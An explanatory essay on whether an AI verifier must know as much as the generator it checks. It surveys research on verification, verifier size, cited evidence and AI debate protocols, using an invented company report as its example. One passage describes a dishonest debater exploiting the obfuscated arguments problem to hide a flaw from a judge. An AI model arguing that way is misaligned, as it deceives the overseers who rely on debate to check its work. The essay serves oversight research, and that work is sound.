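A common reply to this argument is that a verifier only has to recognise a right answer, which may take less knowledge than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) tested this with 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an invented disease. They trained eight openly available models on sentences that stated the facts in different ways. During training, they asked each model both to produce the answers and to judge whether a given answer was right.

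All eight models learned to judge the answers before they could produce them. At some stages, a model judged answers well above chance but produced almost no right ones. Further training on unrelated facts also harmed the models' ability to produce answers much more than their ability to judge them.

Larger models showed a similar pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For the least documented events, the models could neither produce nor judge the answers. For better documented events, they could judge answers but not produce them, and for the best documented, they could do both. They never fully reached that last stage for lottery numbers.

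These results weaken the claim that a verifier must know as much as the generator. To reject a wrong founding year, the verifier needs only enough information to tell that year from the right one. But each test involved a single short fact, so the results don't show that a verifier can recognise a conflict between distant passages as easily.

Updating a fact caused a different problem. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer, the models produced that answer but accepted the old one as well. A model that first learned that Tarnbeck began in 2011 and later that it began in 2016 might approve both dates in the same report.

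The reply also has some theoretical support. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems are harder to solve than to check. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that an intractable writing task can become manageable with access to a verifier that can decide whether a prefix has any acceptable continuation.

For example, a program can solve a Sudoku by trying digits in each cell until the verifier accepts one, then moving on to the next cell. With nine digits and 81 cells, this takes at most 729 checks. The generator's task is easy because the verifier does the hard part of telling whether a partial solution belongs to a full one, which is exactly what jessicat's overseer could not do.

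*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that networks with few layers can often check a solution, while planning one is harder. In the paper's own experiment, three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answered mathematics questions in turn, each able to read the earlier answers. The models then trained with the last answer as a reference, without information about which answers were right. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three collections of problems, so a group of weak models can provide a useful signal. However, the problems were short and had numerical answers, which are much easier to compare than reports.

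### How large a verifier needs to be

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, compared verifiers of different sizes while training models to answer questions about long documents. The model being trained quotes passages from the document as it reasons. A separate model, the verifier, scores each quotation s by how much easier the question and document make it to predict:

reward(s) = 1 − loss(s, given the question and document) / loss(s, given neither)

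The loss is the average of −log p over the quotation's tokens, where p is the probability the verifier assigns to each token. If the document reduces the loss from 4 to 0.4, the reward is 0.9. The model also receives a reward if its final answer matches the correct one, which is supplied to the training program in advance.

The table shows scores on 503 multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get about 25%:

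| Training reward | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer and format only | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| With a verifier of 1.7 billion parameters | 34.6% | 35.1% |
| With a verifier of 4 billion parameters | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| With a verifier of 32 billion parameters | 36.8% | 36.1% |

Increasing the verifier from 4 to 32 billion parameters improved the score by only about 0.6 points, or three questions out of 503. Even the smallest verifier helped both models, although it was less than half the size of one and about a fifth the size of the other.

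But the verifier never checked whether an answer was right, and a passage copied word for word from a document is easy to predict whether or not it answers the question. The verifier also had the full document in its prompt, and the training texts were only up to 32,000 tokens long. So the experiment suggests that a verifier can be smaller than the generator, but not that it can work without the context.

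### Evidence that the writer supplies

A generator can make checking easier by stating what each claim depends on. For example, it could write "in its third year (founded in 2011, see page 2)" on page 25, and a verifier would compare only two short passages. If each of the 300 claims in the report cited two other passages, and every claim and passage had 100 tokens, the verifier would read 300 × 3 × 100 = 90,000 tokens. This total grows only in proportion to the report's length.

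Lean proofs take this idea furthest, since every step names the results it uses. For some tasks, a verifier needs even less. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a theorem that lets a verifier check a proof rewritten in a special code by reading just three randomly chosen bits. Each check catches a false proof with at least some fixed probability, however long the proof is, so a verifier can repeat the check until a miss is very unlikely. This works because the code spreads any mistake across the whole proof. An ordinary report has no such code, so a wrong date stays in one place and a random check will probably miss it.

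This theorem applies only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition, which excludes steps that depend on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends some efficient methods of checking a single writer's work to calculations that can use an outside source of answers, such as human judgement.

References from the generator have two main limits. First, a generator that has lost track of page 2 won't refer to it on page 25. Second, a short list of quotations can't prove that a report is consistent, though two quotations are enough to prove that it contradicts itself. A separate verifier that looks for contradictions may help.

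### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. For a long report, one system would defend the text and the other would try to find a mistake. If the second system points to passages on pages 2 and 25, the judge has to read only those passages.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) apply this to long tasks such as drafting a legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions but having experts read every draft would be too expensive. In their basic method, one debater writes out every step of the work, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If people always judge the same question the same way, the number of human judgements the method needs doesn't grow with the contract's length.

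People often disagree, so the paper also has a version for uncertain judgements. In one example, a debater reviews studies of caffeine and learning, excludes one for a flaw in its method, and predicts that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the question, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

This version is much further from practical use. Even when small shifts in human opinion have little effect on the final result, the published method requires about 192 × 150² × ln 100 judgements of the disputed step, or nearly 20 million. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, but the number of judgements also grows with the square of the result's sensitivity to those shifts.

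*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge has to read in theory. If a circuit of m simple logical steps can compute the answer, one debater writes down the result of every step and the other names a faulty one. The judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which give the number of the step, its result and its two inputs. This is about 23 bits for a million steps. The debaters still do all the work, and the theory assumes that both have unlimited computing power.

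The same paper proves that if the right answer can depend on any of n bits, the judge has to read at least log₂ n of them. This is because a judge that reads k bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can reach at most 2^k different bits. The judge may skip nearly the whole text in any one debate, but it must be able to check any part a debater points to.

In some experiments, the judge can't see the text and has to answer a question about a story from what the debaters, who have read it, say. Researchers have tested debate mostly with language models as both debaters and judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites three such studies from 2023 and 2024 and describes the results as positive signs that debate makes judgements more accurate. But the judge in these tests starts with a specific question. It is harder to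 search a 30-page report for a contradiction that nobody suspects, and the opponent has to do most of the searching.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose a report forecasts Tarnbeck's revenue in 200 steps and reaches a figure larger than the market for robots. The forecast must contain a mistake, but every step may look reasonable. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can exploit it by breaking an easy question into parts too hard to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it also arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing it.

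Their answer is to change who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides an argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the faulty step in the forecast, the estimator can give each of the 200 steps 99%. If the steps are treated as independent, the whole forecast then has a probability of 0.99^200, or about 13%. The prover loses unless it can show that an estimate is wrong.

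This rule can also make a correct argument lose. The method works for honest provers only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the conclusion. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected this definition after an error in the main theorem.

The claim that a long report contains no contradictions may often be unstable. For the Tarnbeck report, all 44,850 pairs of claims have to be consistent. If each pair independently has a 99.999% chance of being consistent, the whole report has a 64% chance. If the chance for each pair is 99.99%, the chance for the whole report falls to 1%. Neither debater could estimate probabilities that precisely, so even a consistent report might fail. A narrower claim, such as that all the dates agree, involves fewer pairs and would be less sensitive to errors in those estimates.

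Combining related evidence is also difficult. Five sections of a report may each draw a reasonable conclusion from the same press release, and a reader may count them as five independent pieces of support. Every section could pass its own check while the overall conclusion was much too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods have no good solution to this yet.

### What the whole checking system has to represent

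None of these replies refutes the second premise. A checking process that responds the same way to a consistent report and a contradictory one can't tell them apart. But the replies show that no single model has to represent every link.

The argument's conclusion also compares how well the verifier and the generator model context overall, when only the connection the generator missed matters. A generator that contradicts page 2 on page 25 has failed to connect the two passages, at least on that occasion. To catch the mistake, a verifier has to handle that connection better than the generator did, but it can be much worse at everything else. A short script that subtracts years can't write a report, but it does the subtraction every time it runs. Even another copy of the generator may succeed if it works on a single question, as in the VeriHarness case.

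The strongest defensible version of the argument applies to the whole checking system, which includes every model, script, note, reference and opponent that helps to produce the verdict. To catch every mistake, the system must represent every link the generator can get wrong, precisely enough to distinguish correct from incorrect output. The part that represents a link must also be able to affect the verdict.

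For the Tarnbeck report, one small model could extract the founding year from page 2, another could extract "third year" and 2019 from page 25, and a script could compare them. None of the three would need to read the full report, but the system would still have to establish that "the company" on page 25 is Tarnbeck and send both dates to the script. If it fails at either, a stronger model that reads only page 25 won't find the contradiction.
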